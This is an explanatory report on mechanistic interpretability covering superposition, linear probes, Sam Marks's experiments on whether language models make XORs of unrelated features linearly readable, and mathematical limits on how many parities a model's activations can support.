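# XOR Features and Superposition: Can Interpretability Methods Cope with Exponentially Many Features?

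## What are features, superposition and XORs?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its output. Much of their work is finding features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is about football", that leave a recognisable trace in those numbers. In January 2024, Sam Marks reported that simple classifiers could also read exclusive-or (XOR) combinations of unrelated features out of a language model, for instance whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains 'not'" is true. If this holds in general, a model with N features might have about 2^N once XORs are counted. The question is then whether interpretability methods can pick out the original N or still work with the larger number.

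### Activation vectors, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. The model's design fixes the length of this list, d. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical value. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. Each text then becomes a point, and a property that many texts share may correspond to a direction.

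Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and tentatively favours one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature broadly, as any function that assigns a number to each input text. A feature in this sense depends only on the text, so it exists whether or not any model keeps track of it. The rest of this report uses this definition, mostly for features that are 1 when true and 0 when false.

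The idea that models store features as directions goes back to word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words. In some of these, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen". Researchers look for such directions with linear probes. They collect activation vectors for texts whose feature values they know, fit one weight to each of the d coordinates, and classify a new text by whether the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The probe divides the space in two along a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A feature is *readable* if some linear probe classifies it accurately.

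A feature is *used* if its representation changes the model's later computation or output. The direct test is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. Readable features can fail this test, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) illustrates with small recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. Probes recovered a property of the input well above chance even when that property was random noise with respect to the task. Networks with fewer dimensions encoded less of the irrelevant property but did the main task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity fills up with information the network doesn't need for the task.

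*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. By this definition, an XOR that can be read from the activations but has no causal role is not a feature. However, a researcher who has trained an accurate probe still does not know whether the probe's direction meets the causal requirement.

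### Superposition and interference

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, but there are others.

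Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues identify an equilateral triangle as the best arrangement when all three are equally important and equally rare:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector of a text is the sum of the arrows of its active features. We read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The inner product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. This −0.5 is interference, the error that one active feature adds to the reading of another because their arrows are not perpendicular.

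| Active features | Activation vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the errors are negative, and a ReLU (a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes them. With two active, the readings for both fall by half, but a threshold of 0.25 still identifies correctly which of the three features are active. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the text looks the same as one with no active features.

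The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each of the three is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the texts with any active feature have two or more. If each were active in half of all texts, the share would be about 57%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence in small networks trained to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network stored all of them as the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

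Overlaps can be far smaller in a real model, which has many more than two dimensions. Suppose we choose directions at random by setting every coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. Garg and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the chance of an overlap above μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2) for any one pair. Adding up this chance over all pairs gives the number of directions that can coexist. For μ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, a random draw of about 20,000 directions has at least an even chance of keeping every overlap below the limit. Doubling d raises that number to about 550 million, because it grows exponentially with d, but only doubles the number of exactly perpendicular directions.

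We can also see this geometrically. Each direction rules out a cap of the sphere around itself, where any new direction would overlap with it too much. In high dimensions, each cap covers an exponentially small share of the sphere's surface, so a great many directions fit before the caps cover it.

Small overlaps can still add up. If ten other features are active and each overlaps by 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is 1, as large as the signal. Usually the signs differ and much of the error cancels. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses this typical case separately from the worst case. It also distinguishes errors on inactive features, which can push the reading over the threshold and produce a false positive, from errors on active features, which can hold the reading below the threshold and produce a false negative.

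### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The claim that models store features linearly combines two claims, which Garg and colleagues separate. Write zᵢ(ℓ) for the value of feature i on a text ℓ, and f(ℓ) for the activation vector. *Linear representation* is the claim that

f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + z₂(ℓ)a₂ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ

In words, the activation vector is a weighted sum of m fixed directions, one per feature, with the feature values as weights. *Linear accessibility* concerns the way back. It requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature such that

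|⟨bᵢ, f(ℓ)⟩ − zᵢ(ℓ)| < ε

for every text in the set under study. The angle brackets denote the inner product, and ε is the error one is willing to accept. Putting the first formula into the second shows what the probe measures:

⟨bᵢ, f(ℓ)⟩ = zᵢ(ℓ)⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + (the sum of zⱼ(ℓ)⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j)

A good probe makes ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ close to 1 and every ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ for j ≠ i close to 0. The representation directions need not be perpendicular. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), 45 degrees away, the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" both read their features without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The vector that reads a feature can therefore differ from the vector that writes it.

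The triangle shows how the first claim can hold without the second. Its activation vectors are weighted sums of the arrows by construction, and for texts with at most one active feature a ReLU recovers the values exactly. No linear probe can do this, because the three arrows sum to zero, so any probe's readings of them also sum to zero. The correct readings (1 for the probe's own feature and 0 for the other two) sum to 1, so at least one reading must be off by a third or more. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, linear reading needs considerably more dimensions than non-linear reading. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that interpretability work routinely conflates the two claims. They add that a boundary that is flat in the space of feature values can bend once the model has compressed those values into fewer dimensions, so a linear probe may fail on a feature that the model represents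 linearly.

Readability, as defined earlier, is a looser requirement than a small ε, because the weighted sum only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. In the triangle, this holds for texts with up to two active features.

### The geometry of XOR

Two true-or-false features a and b can occur in four combinations. Their conjunction (AND) is true when both are true, their disjunction (OR) when at least one is, and their exclusive or (XOR), written a⊕b, when exactly one is.

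| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four combinations of a and b form the corners of a square, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The line a + b = 1.5 separates (1, 1), where AND is true, from the other three corners. The line a + b = 0.5 separates (0, 0), where OR is false, from the other three. XOR is true at two diagonally opposite corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and false at the other two. If a line had both true corners on one side, the centre of the square would be on that side too, because it lies midway between them. The centre also lies midway between the false corners, so it would have to be on their side as well, and therefore no line can separate the two pairs. A line can classify at most three corners correctly, which gives 75% accuracy if the four combinations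 are equally common. Of the sixteen Boolean functions of a and b, only XOR and its negation cannot be separated by a line.

A third dimension removes the obstacle. Give each corner a height equal to the product ab, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. Lifting that one corner off the page lets a plane pass between the true pair and the false pair. To find the plane, note that a⊕b is true in two cases that exclude each other: a without b, and b without a. With values 0 and 1, "a without b" is a(1 − b) and "b without a" is b(1 − a). Their sum is

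a⊕b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of a, b and ab. If a model already represents a and b linearly, the only new term in the XOR is the conjunction ab.

A linear probe can read AND from a and b alone by comparing a + b with a threshold, but to read XOR it also needs the product ab. The comparison happens in the probe, so it doesn't put ab in the activation vector. Because ab is not a weighted sum of a and b, a non-linear step in the network has to add it. One neuron is enough: a ReLU applied to a + b − 1 outputs 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise. The added quantity doesn't have to be exactly ab. Any quantity works if the effect of a on it depends on b, because it then contains some multiple of ab, and a probe can subtract the rest. With ab available, a linear probe can read all sixteen Boolean functions of a and b.

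The same construction extends to more features. A multi-way XOR, or parity, is true when an odd number of the chosen features are true. For three features it equals a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc, which includes a triple product as well as the pairwise products.

### Basic features, derived features and salience

A *basic* feature is one that the model represents in its own right, and a *derived* feature is a Boolean function of basic ones. Whether a feature is basic depends on the model and can't be determined from its logical formula. For example, "the previous word is 'New' and the current word is 'York'" is written as a conjunction, but a language model has good reason to represent the city directly. XOR makes basic features especially hard to identify because it is symmetrical: if c = a⊕b, then a = b⊕c and b = a⊕c. Given three readable features related in this way, we can't tell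 from the algebra alone which two are basic.

*Salience*, the amount by which activation vectors vary along a direction, might distinguish them. Suppose that switching from false to true moves the activation vector by 10 units along the direction for a, and by 1 unit along a separate direction for a⊕b, with random noise of about 0.1 along each direction. A probe can classify either feature almost perfectly, since even the smaller gap is ten times the noise. But if true and false are equally common, the variance due to the feature is 25 for a and 0.25 for a⊕b, a hundredfold difference that the probe's accuracy on each would not show.

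## Do language models make XORs of unrelated features readable?

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features almost perfectly in LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. A linear probe can read an XOR only if some non-linear step in the network has added an interaction between the two features. Such an interaction is useful for "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", which together identify a famous person, but it has no obvious use for unrelated features, so we would have expected a probe for their XOR to reach at most 75% accuracy.

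### How the claim arose

The test came out of a disagreement in a comment thread. Researchers at Google DeepMind had published a critique of contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a "truth" direction without labelled examples. In one of their experiments, the method appeared to find the XOR of two surface features: whether a text contained "true" or "false", and whether it contained "banana" or "shed". Marks doubted this was possible because the method first subtracts averages, which prevents any linear probe from reading whether the word was "true" or "false". He expected this step to remove combinations involving that word as well.

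Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the critique, replied that the subtraction removes the direction for the word but leaves a separate direction for the XOR. He suggested that the model uses three dimensions for two variables, one each for a, b and a⊕b. The four combinations then have the coordinates

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0)

Like the product ab, the third coordinate lets a linear probe read every Boolean function of a and b. For example, "a and b" equals ½(a + b − a⊕b), and "a without b" equals ½(a − b + a⊕b). Later layers could obtain any of these functions without another non-linear step, so Shah thought a model might store the XOR by default. He said he had seen the pattern in activation plots that the paper did not include.

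Shah did not claim that this would happen for arbitrary features. He noted that a third dimension might take up too much capacity and that Boolean functions of two variables might rarely be useful. In the case under discussion, an XOR was specifically useful because a "Yes" or "No" after a statement is correct if exactly one of "the answer is No" and "the statement is true" holds. Shah guessed that models would do something similar in other natural contexts, but he called this speculation.

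Marks tested a more general claim, which he named the representation of arbitrary XORs (RAX). In its strongest form, RAX says that whenever a language model makes a and b readable, it also makes a⊕b readable, even if there is no reason for it to do so. For example, a model that represents "has positive sentiment" and "relates to soccer" in layer 5 might represent their XOR in layer 6. Marks thought the claim "absolutely bonkers" before he ran the experiments. He says that the model "linearly represents" the features, but he means only that an accurate linear probe exists. He would normally reserve the phrase for directions that the model also uses.

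### The Alice and Bob experiment

The texts came from two datasets that Marks had used in earlier work on truth. One contains about 1,500 true and false statements that a city is in a certain country, and the other contains their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Three features describe each text: *has_alice* is true if it begins with "Alice:", *has_not* if it contains the word "not", and *label* if the statement is true. Texts of this form have the following values:

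| Text | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice⊕has_not | has_not⊕label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Lyon is in France. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Osaka is in Peru. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob: The city of Leeds is not in Chile. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Porto is not in Portugal. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Marks recorded the layer 14 activation vector at the last token of each text, which is always the full stop. Because this token is the same in every text, a probe there can only read information that the model has moved from earlier positions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of a similar choice in six small models using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). Without the final full stop, the last word of a statement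 was the one that made it true or false, and the AUC averaged 0.534 before the first layer. With the full stop, it was 0.500 at the same point.

For each feature and each XOR, Marks trained a linear probe on 80% of the texts and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. The XOR probes had perfect or very nearly perfect accuracy.

It is not surprising that has_not⊕label is readable. This XOR, shown in the last column of the table, is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the statement contains "not", and that information is useful for judging the statement. The readability of has_alice⊕has_not is more surprising, because this XOR has no such interpretation. Marks chose the prefix so that its XOR with "not" would be of no use to the model, and the result for this XOR is the main evidence for RAX.

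He then varied the texts. In one version, the name came at the end and the probe read the name's activation vector. In another, each text was a passage generated by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and the features were *has_true* and *has_banana*. This resembles a test that he and Shah had discussed in the thread. The XOR probes again reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy.

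The XOR was much less salient than the two features it combines. Marks computed the principal components of the activation vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. In the Alice and Bob data, has_not lay along the first component and has_alice along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

RAX is a claim about all pairs of readable features, but these experiments cover only a few pairs, most involving the presence of particular words. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), evidence that a model represents one feature linearly likewise does not justify the same conclusion about another.

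### What a probe can achieve without the XOR

The four combinations of has_alice and has_not are equally common in Marks's data, so a probe that reads only "has_alice or has_not" predicts their XOR with 75% accuracy. Therefore, 75% accuracy is no evidence that the XOR is readable, although it would seem fairly good for most other features.

One of Marks's variants removes this shortcut. He subtracted the average activation vector of the negated statements from each negated statement's vector, and did the same for the statements without "not". Both groups then average zero, and a linear probe can no longer read has_not accurately. The probes for has_alice⊕has_not and has_not⊕label still did well.

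Shah's coordinates show why this is informative. Let a be has_alice and b be has_not. If the model stored only a and b, the subtraction would leave both groups, statements with and without "not", at the same two points, −0.5 and +0.5 along a. A linear probe for the XOR would then be right only half the time, so the baseline for this variant is 50%. If the model also stores a⊕b, the pairs (a, a⊕b) become (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) for statements without "not", and (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) for those with it, so the second coordinate gives the XOR directly.

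Marks also checked whether any network of the same size and shape would give the same result. He shuffled the numbers in each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices along the last dimension, which preserves many of the weights' statistical properties but destroys what the model learned in training. The probes could still read has_alice and has_not, because the token "Alice" enters the network as the same vector every time. They could not read label, which requires knowledge about cities. The probe for has_alice⊕has_not did not exceed 75% accuracy. The XOR's readability in the original model therefore depends on training, not just on the network's non-linear steps.

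### Doubts about the data and attempts to replicate

Readers of the post noticed that some accuracies in the shuffled network were below 50%. On a balanced feature, a probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%, so a much lower score suggests a problem with the data.

Marks had about 3,000 texts, 2,400 of them for training, and the activation vectors of LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 coordinates. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) discusses Cover's theorem, which implies that a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space can produce almost any division of a set of points into two classes if there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. A probe with 5,120 weights can therefore fit 2,400 training texts whether or not their labels mean anything. Only its accuracy on the test texts is informative, and the test texts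 were not independent of the training texts.

Suppose the data contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If a random split puts all five true statements and three of the false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned the rule "India means true" will get both wrong. Because the full dataset is balanced, any accidental pattern in the training set leaves the opposite pattern in the test set. Marks agreed that this was enough to explain the low scores.

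This overlap lowers accuracy, so it does not explain the high scores for XORs. A different overlap could have raised the score for has_not⊕label. A statement and its negation have the same value for this XOR, so a probe that had memorised the city would have an advantage if one was in the training set and the other in the test set. But they have opposite values for has_alice⊕has_not, so the same memorising would lower that score. These overlaps are therefore less likely to have inflated the result for has_alice⊕has_not, which is the more surprising of the two.

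Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts. Each consisted of a passage generated by LLaMA-13B, the model's most likely or hundredth most likely next token, "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". He saw the rerun mainly as a check that scores far below 50% do not recur with more data. He was surprised at how badly the probes did on has_true, but thought this reasonable because "true" or "false" came one token before the position he was probing. The rerun provides little evidence about whether RAX extends beyond individual words, and Marks said a deeper test would need clearly readable features that are not tied to single tokens.

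One reader tried such a feature and could not reproduce the result. The reader used an unnamed internal model and 100,000 Amazon product reviews to probe for the XOR of the name prefix and the review's sentiment. Probes for the two components scored above 90%, but scores for the XOR probes varied by layer and were at most 75%.

The comparison is not quite fair to RAX, since sentiment was harder to read than the features in Marks's data. Suppose a probe reads the prefix perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy. Combining the two readings correctly would give the right XOR 90% of the time, while an OR probe would be right 70% of the time. The observed accuracy was 75%, much closer to the OR probe's 70%. The reader described the result as low-confidence, and the model, the texts and the amount of data all differed from Marks's. Reviews are longer and more varied than statements about cities,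 and another reader suspected that the original result might depend on short, simple and uniform texts.

A further attempt used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters and publicly released copies from many stages of training. The XOR probe beat 75% only at the last layer of the copy from training step 16,000. This is weak evidence, because a small excess over 75% could arise by chance at the best of many layers and training stages. Vicidomini estimated the size of this effect in a different model by randomly swapping the true and false labels of 45 pairs of statements and then choosing the best layer. The AUC of that layer averaged 0.588, although the swapped labels carried no information.

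### Features that are a matter of degree

So far, we have treated each feature as having one of two exact values, so the four combinations of a and b are four points. Marks relied on this assumption when he wrote that a model that makes a and b each readable automatically makes "a and b" and "a or b" readable too. A reader objected that this doesn't follow from his definition.

The counterexample uses two independent quantities, x₁ and x₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let a be true when x₁ is above 0.5, and b when x₂ is above 0.5. A linear probe can read each feature perfectly. But the texts now fill a square, and "a and b" is true only in its upper right quarter, which no straight line can separate from the rest. The best diagonal line, x₁ + x₂ = 4/3, misclassifies one text in twelve.

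Marks accepted that his definition fails in this case but considered the case unusual. He expects the activation vectors for each combination of features to cluster around a central point and become rarer further away, with a spread that is small compared with the distance between the centres. For such features, the four-point picture is nearly right, and a line can separate the true cases of AND or OR from the false ones with few errors. The reader who pressed the objection broadly agreed but had doubts about the precise condition.

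The condition is easy to meet for a prefix, which is either "Alice" or "Bob", but less plausible for the sentiment of a review, which can be mildly positive or mixed. The 75% baseline also falls, because in the evenly filled square the best diagonal line for the XOR is right only two-thirds of the time. A score of 70% on the XOR of two graded features could therefore reflect some real interaction between them, though the same score would not for features with two sharp values.

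### Evidence from later work

LLaMA-2 and Pythia both date from 2023, and no published study appears to have tested RAX on a newer language model. Several later studies probe for XORs or related combinations, but in models for which computing them was useful or in tasks that test RAX only indirectly.

The best-studied case is has_not⊕label. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes truth in language models with two directions. The general truth direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. Along the second direction, negation reverses the order of true and false, so has_not⊕label can be read along it. Vicidomini examined this structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B by finding the main direction along which activation vectors differed between paired true and false statements, some negated and some not. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the has_not⊕label direction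 and only 0.157 with the general truth direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

In this case, the XOR is more salient than label, one of the two features we built it from. That makes sense if the model first computes whether the city is in the country and then accounts for "not". The fact about the city would then be the basic feature and label the derived one. The result shows that an XOR can be prominent in a newer model, but it doesn't support the claim that XORs of unrelated features are prominent too.

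*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to predict a row of cells in which each new cell is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbouring cells, but their accuracy on the XOR was at chance. After the second layer, it rose to 98.4%. The XOR therefore became readable later than information about its components, even though these networks needed the XOR for their task.

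*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a case closer to Marks's, a small network whose task is to compute ANDs. A linear probe could also read XORs from it, but the reported coefficients imply a weight vector about 2.4 times as long as for a single input feature. This agrees with the low salience Marks observed, since a probe needs larger weights when the activations vary little along the direction it reads.

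*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) provides some evidence against the strong form of RAX. It compares linear probes with probes that can also multiply two linear readings, and so can compute the product ab themselves. On a task involving agreement between tokens, the multiplying probes improved the AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points across Pythia models of different sizes. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the linear probes must have scored about 0.83 or less. Agreement between two yes-or-no properties is the negation of their XOR, so if linear probes could already read that XOR, the multiplication should have added little. However, the comparison was not designed to test RAX, which applies only when linear probes can read both components accurately.

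## How many features does the argument add, and how many can a model hold?

The evidence covers only a few pairs of features, but Marks drew a conclusion about interpretability methods in general. If RAX is true, he argued, these methods must either distinguish XORs from basic features or keep working when the number of features grows exponentially. Whether the number grows that fast is partly a mathematical question, because not every XOR can be readable in a space with a few thousand dimensions.

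### The argument

According to Marks, many proposed uses of interpretability follow the same pattern. Researchers begin with a low-effort search that yields a fairly small set of features with some property. They may then narrow the set with more laborious methods, such as inspecting each feature by hand or tracing how the network computes it. Finally, they do something with the remaining features.

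His example is a probe for what a model believes. The search, which takes little effort, consists of training probes that separate true statements from false ones in labelled data. Some of these probes may track a different property that happens to agree with truth in the data, such as whether smart humans think the statement is true. Finding and discarding them takes a lot of effort. The last step is to use a probe that remains.

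XORs add candidates to the set that the low-compute search returns. Let t be "the statement is true" and b be "the text is about geography", and suppose that every training text is about geography. Then b is always 1, so t⊕b is always the opposite of t. A probe for t⊕b with its sign reversed classifies every training text correctly but misclassifies every statement about another subject. Each readable feature that is constant in the training data produces one such candidate. If multi-way XORs are readable too, each combination of constant features produces another. With 200 constant features, there would be 2^200 candidates, or about 10^60, which is too many for researchers to inspect by hand as they could with a hundred.

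This argument needs three premises. The first is that XORs are readable in general, and there is still little evidence for this. The second is that the low-compute search finds them, which depends on what researchers search for. XORs qualify if a feature only has to be accurately readable by a linear probe, but they may not if the model also has to use it.

The third premise, that more candidates make the later steps harder, is less obvious than it seems, because a good test can eliminate half of the candidates at once. Suppose we had labelled texts in which 1,000 features took random values independently of one another. A parity other than t would agree with t on about half of these texts, so each text would rule out about half of the remaining wrong parities. A little over 1,000 texts would probably eliminate all of them, even if we started with 2^1000.

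Ordinary texts are much less informative. If b is true in 1% of texts, t⊕b agrees with t in the other 99%, so researchers can distinguish them only by using the rare texts. Researchers would also have to know which features to vary. Marks could imagine dealing with candidates such as "true according to Alice", but controlling for arbitrary Boolean functions of unwanted features by adding data seemed to him "totally unmanageable".

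### Counting the XORs

Each multi-way XOR combines a subset of the basic features. Three features a, b and c give three pairwise XORs and one three-way XOR, for a total of seven features including the original three. In general, N features have 2^N subsets, and every subset except the empty one gives either a basic feature or an XOR. For N = 1,000, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairwise XORs. There are about 2^1000 multi-way XORs, a number with 302 digits.

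The strong form of RAX leads from the smaller number to the larger one because it applies to its own results. If a and b are readable, so is a⊕b. Then a⊕b and c are both readable, so a⊕b⊕c must be too, and we can continue until we have combined all N features.

Boolean functions are a larger class of combinations than XORs. There are 16 Boolean functions of two features, 256 of three, and 2^(2^N) of N. Shah's observation about two features extends to all of these functions. Each is a weighted sum of parities plus a constant, so a model that gave every parity its own coordinate would make every Boolean function readable. This is why Marks worried that a probe might rely on complicated combinations of words rather than the presence of one word.

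Marks saw two ways to resist the conclusion that models hold exponentially more features than we thought. One is that XORs might be by-products of other computations and so take up no extra capacity. A probe can read "a and b" from a and b alone, for example, and nobody counts that as an extra feature the model has to store. The other is that multi-way XORs might not be readable. In that case a⊕b and a⊕c would be readable but a⊕b⊕c would not, even though it is the XOR of two readable features, a⊕b and c.

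These replies affect the argument about methods differently. If XORs use none of the model's capacity, the puzzle about capacity goes away, but these by-products can still pass a researcher's quick search. There would be fewer candidates to search through if multi-way XORs weren't readable, which is the reply Shah favoured. He guessed that pairwise XORs would be common and higher-order ones much rarer, whether XORs arise by accident or because they are useful.

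### A limit on readable parities

Linear probes can read every parity of n true-or-false features only if the number of activation dimensions grows exponentially with n. A reader of Marks's post proved this after another reader asked whether the strongest version of the claim was possible. The proof covers any function that assigns activation vectors to the 2^n combinations of features, whether or not a neural network computes it.

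The proof begins with a table that has one row for each combination of feature values and one column for each parity. An entry is + if the parity is false and − if it is true. The column for the empty set, which contains no features, is + throughout. For two features, the table is:

| a, b | empty set | a | b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | + | + | + | + |
| 1, 0 | + | − | + | − |
| 0, 1 | + | + | − | − |
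| 1, 1 | + | − | − | + |

For n features, the table has 2^n rows and 2^n columns. Any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows, so the columns are perpendicular if we replace the signs with +1 and −1. A square table with this property is called a Hadamard matrix.

If a model with d dimensions makes every parity readable, we can make a second table that lists, for each combination and each parity, the probe's weighted sum minus its threshold. We can choose the signs of the probes so that the entries have the same signs as those in the first table. Each entry is an inner product of two vectors with d + 1 coordinates, including one for the threshold. The second table's rank (its number of independent columns) is therefore at most d + 1.

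*Lower Bound Methods for Sign-rank and their Limitations* (Hatami, Hatami and colleagues, 2022) defines the *sign-rank* of a table of +1s and −1s as the smallest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. For the model, d + 1 must therefore be at least the sign-rank of the Hadamard matrix, which is at least 2^(n/2) by Forster's theorem.

The theorem follows from two bounds on the average margin. We scale all activation vectors and probes to length 1, and define the margin as the distance between an activation vector and a probe's boundary. If a pattern of signs can be achieved in D dimensions, we can stretch the activation vectors until they are spread evenly over all D directions, and adjust the probes so that no vector changes sides. The average margin is then at least 1/D. For a Hadamard matrix with N rows, however, the average margin cannot exceed 1/√N in any number of dimensions,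 because the columns are perpendicular and the length of each activation vector is therefore divided among the parities. So D must be at least √N, which is 2^(n/2) here.

LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so n must satisfy 2^(n/2) ≤ 5,121. This holds for n = 24, where the left side is 4,096, but not for n = 25, where it is about 5,793. So at most 24 features can have all their parities readable, and the strong form of RAX cannot be true for 1,000 features that vary freely.

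The other two methods that Hatami and colleagues list for proving such limits would give much weaker limits here. One uses the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. There are only 2^n parities, so they can label at most n points in every way, and this method shows only that the sign-rank is at least n.

Twenty-four is an upper limit, and it may not be achievable. The obvious arrangement gives each parity its own coordinate, so 5,120 dimensions can hold the 4,095 parities of twelve features but not the 8,191 parities of thirteen. We can do slightly better by fitting three parities, a, b and a⊕b, into two coordinates. We place "neither a nor b" at the centre of a triangle and the other three combinations of a and b at its corners. Each parity is then true at two corners, and a line can separate those two from the third corner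 and the centre.

To extend this to more features, we group them into pairs, add a constant as a third coordinate for each pair, and take every product of one coordinate from each pair. Seven pairs give 3^7 = 2,187 products, and adding a fifteenth feature on its own doubles this to 4,374. Probes can read every parity of the 15 features from these products, because multiplying the readings for the separate pairs gives the sign of the whole parity. The true maximum for 5,120 dimensions is therefore between 15 and 24.

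The limit on margins matters even if there are enough dimensions. If all the parities of 20 features are readable, the average margin is at most 1/1,024 of the length of the activation vector, so a small amount of noise would cause many errors.

The proof assumes that all 2^n combinations occur and that the probes classify every one correctly. Real texts do not meet the first condition, because some features exclude each other and most are absent from any given text. If some combinations never occur, the table has fewer rows and the model may need fewer dimensions. In the extreme case, only a few thousand different activation vectors occur. By Cover's theorem, linear probes could then divide them into two groups in almost any way, including by every parity. Requiring perfect classification is also stricter than requiring readability, which allows a probe to make some errors.

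If every combination of feature values could occur, a model with d dimensions could make at most d features readable, which would rule out superposition even without XORs. When n is greater than d, n boundaries in d dimensions create fewer than 2^n regions, so some combination has no region of its own. The proof is therefore relevant to small groups of features that vary independently, such as a name prefix, a negation and a final word. To find out how many features a model can hold in total, we need to assume that most of them are inactive.

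### Limits for sparse features

Suppose there are m features and at most k are active in any text. The number of dimensions needed depends on how we read the features and whether the reading has to work for every possible set of k active features. For a million features with 100 active, the formulas give the following values if we ignore constant factors:

| Type of reading | Guarantee | Order of dimensions | m = 10^6, k = 100 |
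|---|---|---|---|
| non-linear | all sets of k features; sufficient | k log(m/k) | 920 |
| linear | all sets of k features; necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 |
| linear | all sets of k features; sufficient | k² log m | 138,000 |
| linear | one fixed set, with high probability; sufficient | k log m | 1,380 |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering long lists that are mostly zeros from few measurements. The decoder searches for sets of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector and chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With enough well-chosen dimensions, this search gives exactly the right features, but a linear probe can't carry it out.

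Garg and colleagues prove the two linear results that hold for all sets. To see why k² dimensions are enough, apart from the logarithm, suppose we can tolerate a total error of ε. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features has the same sign and adds up, so each overlap must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

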